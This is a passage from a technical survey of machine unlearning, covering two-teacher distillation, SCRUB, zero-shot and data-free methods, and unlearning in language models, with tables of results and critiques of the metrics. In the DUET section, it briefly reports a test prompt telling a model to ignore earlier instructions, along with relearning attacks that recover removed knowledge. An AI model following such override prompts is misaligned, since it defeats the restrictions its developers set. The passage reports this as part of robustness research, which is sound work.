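| Mushroom | 78 | 4 | 1 | 93 | 4 | 17 |
| Baby | 93 | 82 | 77 | 96 | 92 | 77 |
| Lamp | 77 | 14 | 5 | 94 | 13 | 21 |
| Sea | 97 | 83 | 84 | 96 | 85 | 79 |

The retrained models still put most babies in the right group, because babies look like the boys, girls, men and women that remain. They did this less often for rockets, because few of the remaining vehicles look like them. The two-teacher method followed this pattern without access to a retrained model. Its accuracy on the forgotten class was always within 9 points of the retrained model's on ResNet-18, and within 15 on the transformer. Its accuracy on the retained data stayed within 1.6 points.

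Removing individual examples is closer to what a person asks for under privacy law. Chundawat and colleagues tested this on a small network that sorted recordings of brain activity into five classes to detect epileptic seizures. They removed 50 recordings chosen at random. Accuracy on those 50 was 98 per cent in the original model, 70 per cent in the retrained one, 74 per cent after two-teacher unlearning and 30 per cent after a rival method that they call "Amnesiac".

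In the seizure experiment, accuracy on the retained recordings rose from 72 to 83 per cent during unlearning, ten points above the retrained model, even though the student was meant to copy a teacher that scored 72. The accuracy figures for a forget set of 100 recordings also differ within the paper. The text gives 90 per cent before unlearning, 74 after and 70 for the retrained model, while the table gives 96, 70 and 73. With either set of figures, the method ends within 4 points of retraining on this set.

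In a third test, a network recognized six activities, such as walking, from the phone sensors of 30 people, and the researchers removed all of one person's data. Retraining without person 1 lowered the accuracy on that person's data only from 100 to 99 per cent, since people walk in similar ways. Two-teacher unlearning lowered it to 94 per cent, and the rival method to 53. For person 3, accuracy was 99 per cent after retraining, 95 with two teachers and 76 with the rival method. The two-teacher method lowered accuracy slightly too much, but its results were much closer to those of retraining than the rival's were.

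When a whole class is removed, the error is in the opposite direction. Retraining reduces accuracy on that class to zero, but after the two-teacher method removed one CIFAR-10 class, ResNet-18 still labelled 4 per cent of its images correctly and AllCNN 9 per cent. With ten classes, a random teacher gives the correct one a probability of about a tenth, and the student learns to do the same. Chundawat and colleagues regard this remaining accuracy as better protection for privacy, but it differs from the result of retraining, which they say elsewhere is the goal.

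### The baseline called "Amnesiac"

Chundawat and colleagues describe the amnesiac baseline in these comparisons as fine-tuning with random labels on the forget set. This is random relabelling, one of two methods in the paper they cite by Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh. The other method, which that paper introduced, subtracts stored updates from the model. Chundawat and colleagues wanted a method that works on an already trained model and puts no constraints on its training, which rules out subtraction because it needs a log of updates kept during training.

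The 30 per cent in the seizure test is what random relabelling should produce, because it trains the model on wrong answers. The comparison shows that an incompetent teacher pushes the model towards wrong answers less strongly than random labels do. It doesn't test subtraction, which might have done better or worse on 50 recordings depending on the batch size and the length of training. The claim that the two-teacher method is more than twice as fast as "Amnesiac" learning also refers to relabelling. Subtraction takes almost no computation, apart from any repair afterwards.

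### A score for forgetting, and a warning against too much of it

Judging unlearning against a retrained model requires retraining, which is the cost that unlearning should save. Chundawat and colleagues therefore proposed a score that does without one, the zero retrain forgetting (ZRF) metric. It measures how much the unlearned model behaves like a random network on the forget set. Let $M(x)$ be the unlearned model's output and $m$ the average of $M(x)$ and $T_i(x)$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a version of the KL divergence that treats both distributions alike:

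$$\mathrm{JS}\bigl(M(x), T_i(x)\bigr) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(M(x)\,\|\,m\bigr) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(T_i(x)\,\|\,m\bigr)$$

The score subtracts its average over the $n_f$ forgotten examples from 1:

$$\mathrm{ZRF} = 1 - \frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{x\in F}\mathrm{JS}\bigl(M(x), T_i(x)\bigr)$$

The student in the three-class example scores 0.81 before the step and 0.88 after it, using natural logarithms. A model that answered at random would score 1.

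The ideal ZRF score is that of the retrained model, rather than 1. Suppose, in an example from Chundawat and colleagues, that a model must forget Boeing aircraft but still knows other aeroplanes. It should still classify most Boeings as aeroplanes. If it calls them animals or mushrooms while classifying other unfamiliar planes correctly, its behaviour reveals that it was made to forget Boeings, and it must still be able to recognize them to misclassify them so consistently. Chundawat and colleagues call this the Streisand effect, after the way attempts to hide something can draw attention to it. Since the retrained model is usually unavailable, they suggest the score on test data as a stand-in.

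By this standard, the method's own results look worse than its accuracies do. The table gives the ZRF scores for ResNet-18 on the five forgotten classes, and the probability that a membership inference attack takes the forgotten images for training data:

| Forgotten class | ZRF, retrained | ZRF, two teachers | Attack, retrained | Attack, two teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
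| Mushroom | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Baby | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Lamp | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Sea | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The unlearned model's answers are more random than the retrained model's in every row. Chundawat and colleagues interpret a rise in ZRF from 0.87 to 0.99 for rockets as a sign of effective forgetting, but the retrained model scores 0.93. A score near 1 is unsurprising, because the method trains the student to match the incompetent teacher on the forget set, and ZRF measures how well it does so.

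The attack figures also support this. A model retrained without rockets still has an attack probability of 0.52, so retraining does not produce a value near zero. The accuracies of 2 and 3 per cent don't show this difference because both models misclassify nearly all rockets. The retrained model probably assigns many of them fairly confidently to some other class, while the unlearned one spreads its probability almost evenly. Anyone with a few rocket pictures could detect the unlearning by comparing the model's outputs on them with its outputs on other unfamiliar objects. The gap is wider for the transformer, where the attack probability for babies is 0.91 after retraining and 0.14 after unlearning.

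### Choosing the incompetent teacher

If the incompetent teacher only has to be uninformative, it need not be a full-sized network. Chundawat and colleagues tried three random teachers for a larger network, ResNet-34: another ResNet-34, the smaller ResNet-18, and a simple program that assigns equal probabilities and adds noise. After the rocket class was removed, accuracy on rockets was 1, 15 and 5 per cent respectively, against 4 per cent for the retrained model. For mushrooms it was 5, 1 and 11 per cent, against 2 per cent. They call the differences negligible, which is mostly true for the retained data. But accuracy on the forgotten class varied by up to 14 points between these uninformative teachers, and no teacher was best in both cases.

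Another experiment trained the incompetent teacher for one epoch on half of the retain set. This teacher has learned roughly what vehicles look like but was not trained on rockets, so it resembles the retrained model more than a random network does. For rockets, the divergence between the unlearned and retrained models' outputs fell from 0.04 to 0.02, but for mushrooms it rose from 0.04 to 0.08. The extra training cut the speed-up over retraining from about 70 times to about 20.

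*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) gives better support for a partly trained teacher. Its method trains the teacher on a "support set" of examples until it reaches a chosen accuracy on them. Thresholds from 30 to 99 per cent led to much the same final result, so a moderately trained teacher was enough, although the teacher's own accuracy on the forget set kept moving closer to the retrained model's as the threshold rose. Training the teacher this way makes the target more like a retrained model, so the developer depends less on stopping at the right moment, but it requires suitable training data.

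### SCRUB: moving away from a single teacher

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, do without the incompetent teacher. In their method, SCRUB, the original model is the only teacher. The student stays close to it on the retain set and moves away from it on the forget set. With $d(x)$ for the KL divergence between teacher and student on example $x$, $R$ and $F$ for the retain and forget sets, $N_r$ and $N_f$ for their sizes, and $\ell$ for the ordinary training loss, the student minimizes

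$$\frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{x\in R} d(x) \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{N_r}\sum_{(x,y)\in R}\ell(x,y) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x\in F} d(x)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are weights that the developer sets. The minus sign produces the forgetting. If the teacher gives a forgotten photograph 0.90 for cat and the student has slipped to 0.80, the loss pushes the student further down, and the push grows with the gap. An incompetent teacher supplies a destination, whereas SCRUB supplies only a direction, and nothing in the last term makes the student stop.

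Optimizing all three terms together made the loss oscillate. SCRUB therefore alternates between an epoch on the forget set and an epoch on the retain set, then finishes with extra epochs on the retain set to repair any damage. It needs the whole retain set and its labels.

Kurmanji and colleagues argue that the desirable error on the forget set depends on why the data is being removed. To remove a harmful bias, a developer may want as much error as possible, so that the model never repeats the old labels. For a privacy request, the error should be only as high as a retrained model's. For privacy, they add a step called rewinding, in which they save the student after every epoch. When training ends, they measure its error on held-out examples similar to the forget set, such as other pictures of the same class, and return to the saved version whose error on the forget set is closest to that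 figure. The held-out error approximates the retrained model's error on the forget set, because the student never trained on the held-out examples. Rewinding therefore requires this held-out data in addition to the forget set.

Kurmanji and colleagues also retested the two-teacher method. These are results, in per cent, after removing 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18. The last column is the accuracy of a membership attack, for which 50 per cent is chance:

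| Model | Error on test data | Error on retain set | Error on forget set | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 17.4 | 0.0 | 29.7 | 54.0 |
| Two teachers | 23.5 | 14.5 | 34.7 | 59.7 |
| SCRUB without rewinding | 18.0 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 78.0 |

They conclude that the two-teacher method forgets poorly and damages the model. The first two columns show the damage. But on the forget set, the two-teacher method's error is much closer to that of retraining than SCRUB's is, so its forgetting is poor only if the aim is the highest possible error. SCRUB's 70 per cent error makes the forgotten images easy to identify, which is the problem Chundawat's group warned about. Rewinding reduced the attack's accuracy from 78 to 58.7 per cent, about the same as its accuracy against the two-teacher method.

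The stopping point strongly affects the results of smaller requests. When Kurmanji and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-100 images from a larger network, the retrained model got 19 per cent of them wrong. The two-teacher student got 66 per cent wrong after one epoch and 96 per cent after ten, close to the 99 per cent expected from random guessing among a hundred classes. SCRUB with rewinding got 40 per cent wrong. With 20 images, it came much closer to the retrained model, with 23 per cent wrong against 19.5, while the two-teacher student got 55.5 per cent wrong after one epoch.

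The retest was run by Kurmanji and colleagues, who developed SCRUB, a competing method. No code was available, so they wrote their own version of the two-teacher method. They used the entire retain set because 30 per cent of it gave high test errors, and they set the distillation temperature to 4, where the original experiments used 1. Temperature divides the logits before the network turns them into probabilities, so a higher value flattens the outputs being compared. Any of this might explain why they found retain errors of 6 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10, when the original paper reports hardly any loss. The two-teacher method was still faster than SCRUB, running 17 to 20 times faster than retraining on CIFAR-10, compared with 5 to 8 times for SCRUB.

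SCRUB has also performed poorly in some tests by other researchers. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) used it to remove one class from MNIST and one from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The networks still classified 32 and 26 per cent of the forgotten class correctly, respectively, compared with zero after retraining.

### Two teachers for a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position. In *MALTO at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Savelli, Munis and colleagues (2025) adapted the two-teacher loss to language models by computing the KL divergence at every position and averaging. They were competing in a challenge to unlearn sensitive text, which Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*.

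The organisers took two OLMo language models, with one and seven billion parameters, and fine-tuned them until they had memorized 1,387 short documents: invented stories, invented biographies with phone numbers and addresses, and real biographies from Wikipedia. About half the documents formed the forget set and half the retain set, and each team's program received both. The final score was the average of three numbers:

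- a task score for forgetting one half and keeping the other, which is a harmonic mean and so falls to zero if any part of it is zero
- a membership score, which is 1 when an attack does no better than chance
- accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question

Savelli and colleagues had hardware only for the smaller model. As the incompetent teacher, they tried either a generator of random predictions or an earlier version of the model, which is close to an ideal teacher because it had not yet memorized the invented documents. Yet the random generator scored best, with a total of 0.406 and a membership score of 0.984, and it also beat the three standard methods they compared it with.

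The total of 0.406 is the sum of the membership score (0.984) and the MMLU accuracy (0.234), divided by three. The task score contributed nothing. Unlearning reduced the model's score for reproducing the retained documents from 0.991 to 0.000. Its MMLU accuracy ended slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing, though it had started at only 0.265. The organisers disqualified entries for the larger model that lost too much general ability, but set no such limit for the smaller one because it was already near chance. The five best entries for the smaller model scored between 0.483 and 0.688.

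The training settings may be partly to blame. Savelli and colleagues trained their own method with a different optimizer from the comparison methods and ten times their learning rate. Using the pre-memorization model as teacher and mixing the two sets during training preserved slightly more of the retained documents (0.06) but gave a membership score of only 0.462. The experiment shows that the loss can be applied to text and can destroy a model, but not that it can separate two sets of similar documents. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), by the team that came second, warns that membership scores and measures of text overlap can't establish unlearning by themselves.

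### DUET: a teacher with an instruction

With a language model, an easier way to get a teacher that behaves as if it lacked some knowledge is to instruct the model to do so. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) places a hidden instruction before each question, telling the original model to respond as if it had never known about the Harry Potter books. The student is the same model without the instruction, and it trains until it gives the same answers as the teacher. One teacher can fill both the competent and incompetent roles because the instruction changes its answers about Harry Potter and leaves most others unchanged.

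At the start of each answer, the method trains the student to match the teacher's logits for only the 1,000 tokens the teacher scores highest, not its full probability distribution. Tokens such as "Unfortunately" then rank highest, and the names of characters drop out. Matching 5,000 tokens added noise and weakened the forgetting, while matching only one did more harm to other knowledge.

The method needs little data. Zhong and colleagues used 100 questions about the books (1,319 tokens) and 914 tokens of unrelated questions, compared with about 1.44 million tokens in the books themselves. Without the unrelated questions, accuracy on MMLU fell from 61 to 55 per cent. The method doesn't need answers to the questions, so the developer doesn't have to handle the text the model should forget. Zhong and colleagues used another language model to write the questions from the original text, but someone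 who knew the topic could presumably write them by hand.

Zhong and colleagues measured how much a three-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to 500 test questions about Harry Potter overlapped with the correct ones. The overlap score fell from 40.0 to 6.0, while the instructed teacher scored 4.5. The score on unrelated questions fell from 84.3 to 78.3, and MMLU accuracy did not change. They also tested a seven-billion-parameter model on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 64 to 29 per cent in biology and from 44 to 27 per cent in cybersecurity, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

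Training the behaviour into the parameters made it harder to undo. Adding a prompt that told the model to ignore earlier instructions raised the instructed teacher's overlap score from 4.5 to 37.6, nearly back to the original, but raised the student's only from 6.0 to 7.3.

*DUET* trains a model to refuse, but a model never trained on the books would not necessarily decline to discuss them. The method therefore suits a developer who wants a model to stop talking about a subject, and is harder to justify as erasure of somebody's data. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell whether a model has lost the knowledge or still has it and only refuses to discuss it, and that membership attacks and adversarial prompts do not resolve the question.

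### What the student inherits from the original model

Every method so far initializes the student with the original model's parameters. This avoids most of the work of training, but the student starts with everything the original learned, and the loss measures only its outputs.

One way to test whether unlearning has left knowledge behind is to see how easily the model relearns what it forgot. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested this on ten image classes that the two-teacher method had removed. Accuracy on these classes was between 0 and 18 per cent after unlearning, between 70 and 98 per cent after an existing relearning attack, and between 0 and 80 per cent after the paper's own attack. In all ten classes, the existing attack recovered more from the two-teacher model than from a model unlearned by another method, Boundary Shrink. Some recovery proves little, because even a model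 retrained without a class can learn it. But the difference between the two methods suggests that two-teacher unlearning left more knowledge behind.

Evidence from the network's internal representations is more mixed. *RULER* (2026) tested a simplified version of the method on tabular data, using a random teacher for the forget set and the true labels in place of the competent teacher. The method passed the tests based only on outputs. With 1 per cent of the records forgotten, it also moved the forgotten records' internal representations further from those of the retained records than four other approximate methods did.

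Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran a cleaner experiment by giving the student a perfect teacher. They trained a small language model on English and Korean text, and an "oracle" with the same architecture on the English text alone. Korean was the knowledge to remove, so the oracle served as the model retrained without it. They then trained two students, the bilingual model and one with random initial parameters, to imitate the oracle until their outputs were practically identical to its outputs. Finally, they fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and recorded the fastest relearning for each.

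The student that had started from the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that had started from random parameters relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same happened with arithmetic, where the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. So even if a developer could replace the incompetent teacher in the two-teacher method with the retrained model and match that model's outputs perfectly, a student that began as the original could keep a hidden capability that a little training brings back. Lee's group removed broad skills, and the effect might be smaller for a single photograph or biography.

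Their remedy is to unlearn first and distil afterwards. They suppress the unwanted skill with an ordinary method, then use the suppressed model as the teacher for a fresh student. One of the suppression methods they tried, MaxEnt, pushes the model's predictions on forget data towards equal probabilities while training normally on retain data, which is nearly the same as using a random teacher. Because training a fresh student is expensive, they also offer a compromise called UNDO, in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

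$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is the suppressed model, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it starts from scratch. Discarding more of the old model makes the skill return more slowly and the distillation take longer.

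At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. The developer had to label only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted, but distillation ran for up to one full pass over unlabelled pretraining data. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a published model, with text amounting to 0.015 per cent of its original training corpus. The model relearned hazardous knowledge from WMDP more slowly than after ordinary unlearning, but its MMLU score was 4.88 per cent lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to too little distillation, which more computation and pretraining data would remedy.

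## Unlearning when no training data remain

The two-teacher method and its relatives all train on real examples, but a developer may have none left, for instance because a dataset's licence has expired or a public collection has gone offline. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), who also developed the two-teacher method, address this case in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*. They call a method zero-shot if it starts from only the trained model's parameters and the names of the classes to forget, with no forget set, retain set or log of the training. The aim is a model whose outputs resemble the retrained model's, even if its parameters differ.

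Some later papers also call a method zero-shot when it uses the forget set, which gives it far more information. In the strict version, the developer has to create inputs with only the model as a guide to what they should look like.

### Noise in place of photographs

Training normally holds the images fixed and adjusts the parameters. The simpler of the two methods that Chundawat and colleagues propose begins the other way round, by holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the pixels of random noise. For each class to keep, the adjustment lowers the loss until the model confidently assigns the noise to that class. For a class $i$ to forget, it raises the loss by minimizing

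$$-L(M(z), i) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the noise image, $M$ the model and $L$ the usual classification loss. The term with $\lambda$ stops the pixel values from growing without limit. If $i$ is "cat", the result is a pattern that the model considers extremely unlikely to be a cat.

The developer then briefly fine-tunes the model on all the noise images. The anti-cat pattern is still labeled "cat", so training ties the cat output to the wrong features. The noise for the other classes should preserve the model's ability to recognize them.

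The method failed in practice. When Chundawat and colleagues used it to remove one CIFAR-10 class from AllCNN, a small image-recognition network, accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 84 to 20 per cent. On MNIST it fell to 11 per cent, about what guessing among nine digits would give. With LeNet, an older and smaller network, the model still recognized 99 per cent of the images of the digit it was supposed to forget. A model can assign an array of pixels to a class even if the array doesn't resemble a photograph, so fine-tuning on such arrays does little to preserve accuracy on real photographs.

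### Gated knowledge transfer

The second method, gated knowledge transfer, leaves the original model alone and trains a new one to replace it. The original is the teacher $T$. The student $S$ has the same architecture but random initial parameters. A third network, the generator, supplies the images. Each round goes as follows:

1. The generator turns random numbers into a batch of images.
2. The teacher assigns each image a probability for every class.
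3. A gate discards any image to which the teacher gives a probability of $\varepsilon$ or more for a class to be forgotten.
4. Training adjusts the generator so that teacher and student disagree more about the images that passed.
5. Training adjusts the student so that they disagree less.

The generator takes one step for every ten of the student's. Their losses on an image $x$ are

$$L_G = -\mathrm{KL}\bigl(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\bigr), \qquad L_S = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\bigr) + \beta L_{\text{at}}$$

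The generator therefore keeps moving towards whatever the student has not yet learned. The extra term $L_{\text{at}}$ compares the inside of the two networks. For several layers $l$, it takes a map $a_l$ of where in the image the network responds most strongly, scales the map to length 1, and measures how far the student's map is from the teacher's:

$$L_{\text{at}} = \sum_l \left\lVert \frac{a_l^T}{\lVert a_l^T\rVert} - \frac{a_l^S}{\lVert a_l^S\rVert} \right\rVert$$

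For ten classes, Chundawat and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01. Suppose the model must forget cats. An image that the teacher scores as 0.005 cat, 0.60 dog and 0.395 fox passes the gate. An image scored as 0.04 cat, 0.90 dog and 0.06 fox fails, despite its high dog score. The threshold has to be this strict because a network with no information about cats would still assign that class a probability of about 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, training was unstable and never came near the intended result. With 0.1, the generator eventually stopped producing any images that passed.

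Lee and colleagues' experiments suggest that starting from random parameters should leave less hidden knowledge to recover than the two-teacher method does. However, the developer must train a whole network again, and on artificial images.

### The Anamnesis Index and the first results

Because a small change to the last layer can bring accuracy on a class down to zero, Chundawat and colleagues also measure how quickly the model relearns. Let $r(M)$ be the number of training batches that model $M$ needs to get within a margin (here 5 per cent) of the original accuracy on the forgotten classes. The Anamnesis Index is

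$$\mathrm{AIN} = \frac{r(M_{\text{unlearned}})}{r(M_{\text{retrained}})}$$

If the retrained model needs 200 batches and the unlearned one 50, the index is 0.25, which suggests that the unlearned model retained much of the knowledge. The ideal value is 1. A value far above 1 means the unlearned model has unusual difficulty with the class, which could reveal that the class was removed.

These are the results for AllCNN. Accuracies are in per cent and refer to the retained classes:

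| Dataset, classes forgotten | Retrained model | Noise method | Gated transfer | AIN, noise | AIN, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one | 85.72 | 20.48 | 81.97 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, two | 86.30 | 29.59 | 81.70 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| SVHN, one | 93.02 | 72.92 | 92.43 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| SVHN, two | 95.10 | 58.70 | 92.13 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| MNIST, one | 99.25 | 10.57 | 97.12 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
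| MNIST, two | 99.41 | 10.96 | 96.87 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Gated transfer performs well for a method that uses no real images. On CIFAR-10 it kept 82 per cent accuracy on the retained classes, compared with 84 per cent for the two-teacher method, which used real data. Its accuracy on the forgotten classes was zero in every row of the results table.

That zero depends partly on how Chundawat and colleagues chose the final model. Once the student has learned the retained classes, most of its remaining disagreement with the teacher concerns the forgotten one, and some information about that class passes through the gate. In one MNIST run, accuracy on the forgotten digit rose sharply at around epoch 250. Among the versions that still scored zero on the forgotten class, the researchers kept the one with the best retained accuracy. They used real images to find it, which a developer with no data could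 not do. They suggest making substitute test images with DeepInversion, a technique for reconstructing typical inputs from a model. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, accuracy on the substitutes began to rise at almost the same point as accuracy on real images.

The results also depend heavily on the class and the network. When Chundawat and colleagues removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn, accuracy on the remaining classes differed from the retrained model's by as little as 0.1 percentage points for deer and as much as 10.5 for cats and 10.6 for dogs. The gate is a likely cause, because many artificial images of dogs look slightly like cats. With ResNet9, a larger network, retained accuracy was only 57 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 39 per cent on SVHN, compared with 86 and 94 per cent after retraining.

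The index broke down in some of these tests, reaching values of 143, 211 and 212. Chundawat and colleagues attribute these values to the retrained model relearning the class within one epoch, which makes the denominator tiny. A student that performs badly on everything may also be slow to learn anything, so a high value can indicate damage instead of thorough forgetting.

A membership inference attack also could not show whether the student had lost the forgotten class, because it classified every image as training data, including test images that neither network had seen. Chundawat and colleagues attribute this to the generator, whose images train the student to be confident about everything.

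### How the gate starves the student

*Toward Efficient Data-Free Unlearning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains why gated transfer often loses so much accuracy. The generator's reward for an image is the sum over classes of $T_k \ln(T_k/S_k)$, where $T_k$ and $S_k$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to class $k$. The student never learns the forgotten class, so its probability $S_f$ for that class stays very low. If $S_f$ is 0.005 and the teacher gives an image 0.9 for the forgotten class, that class alone adds $0.9\ln(180)$, or about 4.7, to the reward. The reward for an image of a class the student has learned well is close to zero. Training therefore pushes the generator towards images of the forgotten class, which the gate discards. In one SVHN experiment, the gate discarded 78 per cent of the images, but only 45 per cent belonged to the forgotten digit,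 so it also discarded many that could have taught the student something.

Zhang and colleagues tried loosening the gate so that it blocked only images the teacher classified as the forgotten class, but this didn't help. The student still learned to recognize 66 per cent of that class's images on CIFAR-10 and 90 per cent on SVHN, even though it trained only on images that the teacher had assigned to other classes.

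The proposed method makes two changes. Inhibited synthesis reverses the sign of the forgotten classes' terms in the generator's reward, so an image that resembles a forgotten class lowers the reward by 4.7 instead of raising it by that amount. A second filter replaces the gate. It lets every image through but lowers the teacher's logit for the forgotten class to the smallest logit and shares the difference equally among the retained classes. Suppose cat is the forgotten class and the teacher's logits are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox. The cat logit drops by 4 to 1, and the other two gain 2 each, becoming 5 and 3. The probabilities change from 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 to 0.02, 0.87 and 0.12. The ratio between dog and fox stays the same.

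Averaged over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, this raised AllCNN's accuracy on the retained classes from 57.6 per cent with gated transfer to 86.0, compared with 91.4 for the retrained model. Most of the remaining gap comes from the artificial images rather than the forgetting, since a student that learned all ten classes this way reached only 84.9 per cent, while its teacher scored 90.9. With ResNet-18, the Anamnesis Index was still only 0.28, which means the student relearned the forgotten class much faster than a retrained model would.

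The 57.6 per cent for gated transfer is far below the average of about 80 per cent in the original paper. Zhang and colleagues generated images with a different procedure, which may account for part of the difference. Reruns by other groups vary even more. On CIFAR-100, *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Fogarty and colleagues, 2024) reports a retained accuracy of 1 per cent with a vision transformer, no better than chance. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 64 per cent with a ResNet. This sensitivity to network and settings makes the method risky for a developer who has no data to check the result.

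### Why a label cannot pick out one photograph

All of these experiments removed whole classes, and strict zero-shot unlearning cannot remove anything smaller. Each class has its own output in the model, so the developer can find out what the model associates with "cat" by searching for images that raise the cat score. The developer cannot target one particular photograph of a cat this way, because no output corresponds to it.

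Suppose two people each contributed a cat photograph, and each asks for its removal without supplying a copy. A strict zero-shot method would receive the same parameters and the same word, "cat", in both cases, so it could not treat the requests differently. Yet retraining without one photograph gives a different range of models from retraining without the other. Better generators or gates cannot solve this, because the inputs don't identify which photograph to remove.

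Chundawat and colleagues acknowledge this restriction, noting that their method could not remove only one manufacturer's cars from a model with a class for vehicles. They suggest two practical uses. The first is face recognition, where each person is a class, so a name is enough to identify everything the model learned under it. The second is a patient who wants to withdraw medical records, but a diagnostic model has outputs for diseases, not patients, so its developer would need the records themselves or some trace of where they were used in training. The batch index in amnesiac unlearning and the shard list in SISA are such traces, since both identify an example without containing it.

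### With the forget set but nothing else

If the developer can use the forget set, they can identify what the model should unlearn. Protecting the other classes is still difficult, because training on wrong answers damages the model's performance on them and the developer has no retained examples to repair it with.

Foster and colleagues propose JiT ("just in time") unlearning, which avoids wrong answers altogether. They argue that a model can infer a typical example from similar ones, so its output should barely change when the input changes slightly. Around an example that the model had to memorize, the output should change sharply. JiT therefore smooths the model's output $f$ around each forgotten example $x$. It adds random noise $\xi_j$ to the example $N$ times and minimizes the average change in output relative to the size of the noise:

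$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\lVert f(x) - f(x+\xi_j)\rVert}{\lVert \xi_j\rVert}$$

If adding noise of length 2 to a copy of an example changes the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, that copy contributes about 0.14. A typical example already gives a small value and changes the model little. A memorized example usually lies close to the boundary between two classes, and smoothing pulls the boundary towards it.

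On a set of celebrity photographs, JiT reduced accuracy on one person from 94 to 2 per cent and kept 91 per cent on the others, down from 94. Gated transfer kept 2 per cent. Foster and colleagues also removed 100 random CIFAR-10 images, which is closer to an ordinary erasure request. The table gives accuracy on those images and the score of a membership inference attack on them, both in per cent:

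| Network and measure | Original model | Retrained model | JiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, accuracy | 92.0 | 91.0 | 88.7 |
| VGG11, attack | 70.1 | 78.9 | 64.2 |
| Vision transformer, accuracy | 100.0 | 98.8 | 98.0 |
| Vision transformer, attack | 90.8 | 91.8 | 78.8 |

In three of the four rows, the model is further from the retrained one after JiT than before, although Foster and colleagues consider these results competitive with the best existing methods. The differences in accuracy are small compared with the variation between runs, but the transformer's attack score moved 12 points in the wrong direction. By these measures, leaving the model unchanged would have worked at least as well. JiT is also sensitive to its settings, which Foster and colleagues chose with 250 trial runs for each kind of request. Without retained data, a developer would struggle to tell which trials had worked.

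*RKLU* (Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni, 2026) returns to distillation. The target for each forgotten example is the original model's output, with the correct class set to zero and its probability added in equal shares to the other classes. If the model scores a photograph as 0.90 cat, 0.07 dog and 0.03 fox, the target is 0 for cat, 0.52 for dog and 0.48 for fox. When the original model is this confident, the target is almost the same as the average of many random wrong labels, so RKLU differs from random relabelling mainly on examples the model was unsure about.

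The method works well for whole classes. After Kumar and colleagues removed one class of TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, a ResNet-18 kept 66.5 per cent accuracy on the others, compared with 66.3 after retraining and 52 with JiT. The method worked less well for individual images. Removing 500 CIFAR-10 images lowered the network's accuracy on them from 99 to 80 per cent, but test accuracy also fell, from 95 to 82. The model was still only slightly less accurate on the forgotten images than on images it had never seen, which looks more like general damage than selective forgetting. Kumar and colleagues give no retrained model for this test, but retraining without 500 of the 50,000 training images would be very unlikely to lower test accuracy by 13 points.

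A developer can also add noise to the parameters instead of the images. The developer can estimate which parameters most affect the output on the forget set and perturb only those until the loss on that set rises.

### Turning forgotten images into substitutes

Chen and colleagues also use the forget set to make substitutes for the retain set. They change each forgotten image slightly, until the original model assigns it to the class that had been its second choice. A person may still see a cat, but the network now processes the image more like one of a dog. They feed about 100 of these substitutes per class through the model and record the inputs to each layer. These inputs mostly lie along a limited number of directions, and the method removes the part of every unlearning update that lies along them.

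A layer with two weights shows why this protects the other classes. Suppose all inputs from the retained classes have the form $(a, 0)$, so only the first weight affects the layer's response to them. If the unlearning step would change the weights by $(3, 4)$, the projection reduces that change to $(0, 4)$. The response to every retained input stays the same, while the response to a forgotten input such as $(1, 1)$ changes by 4.

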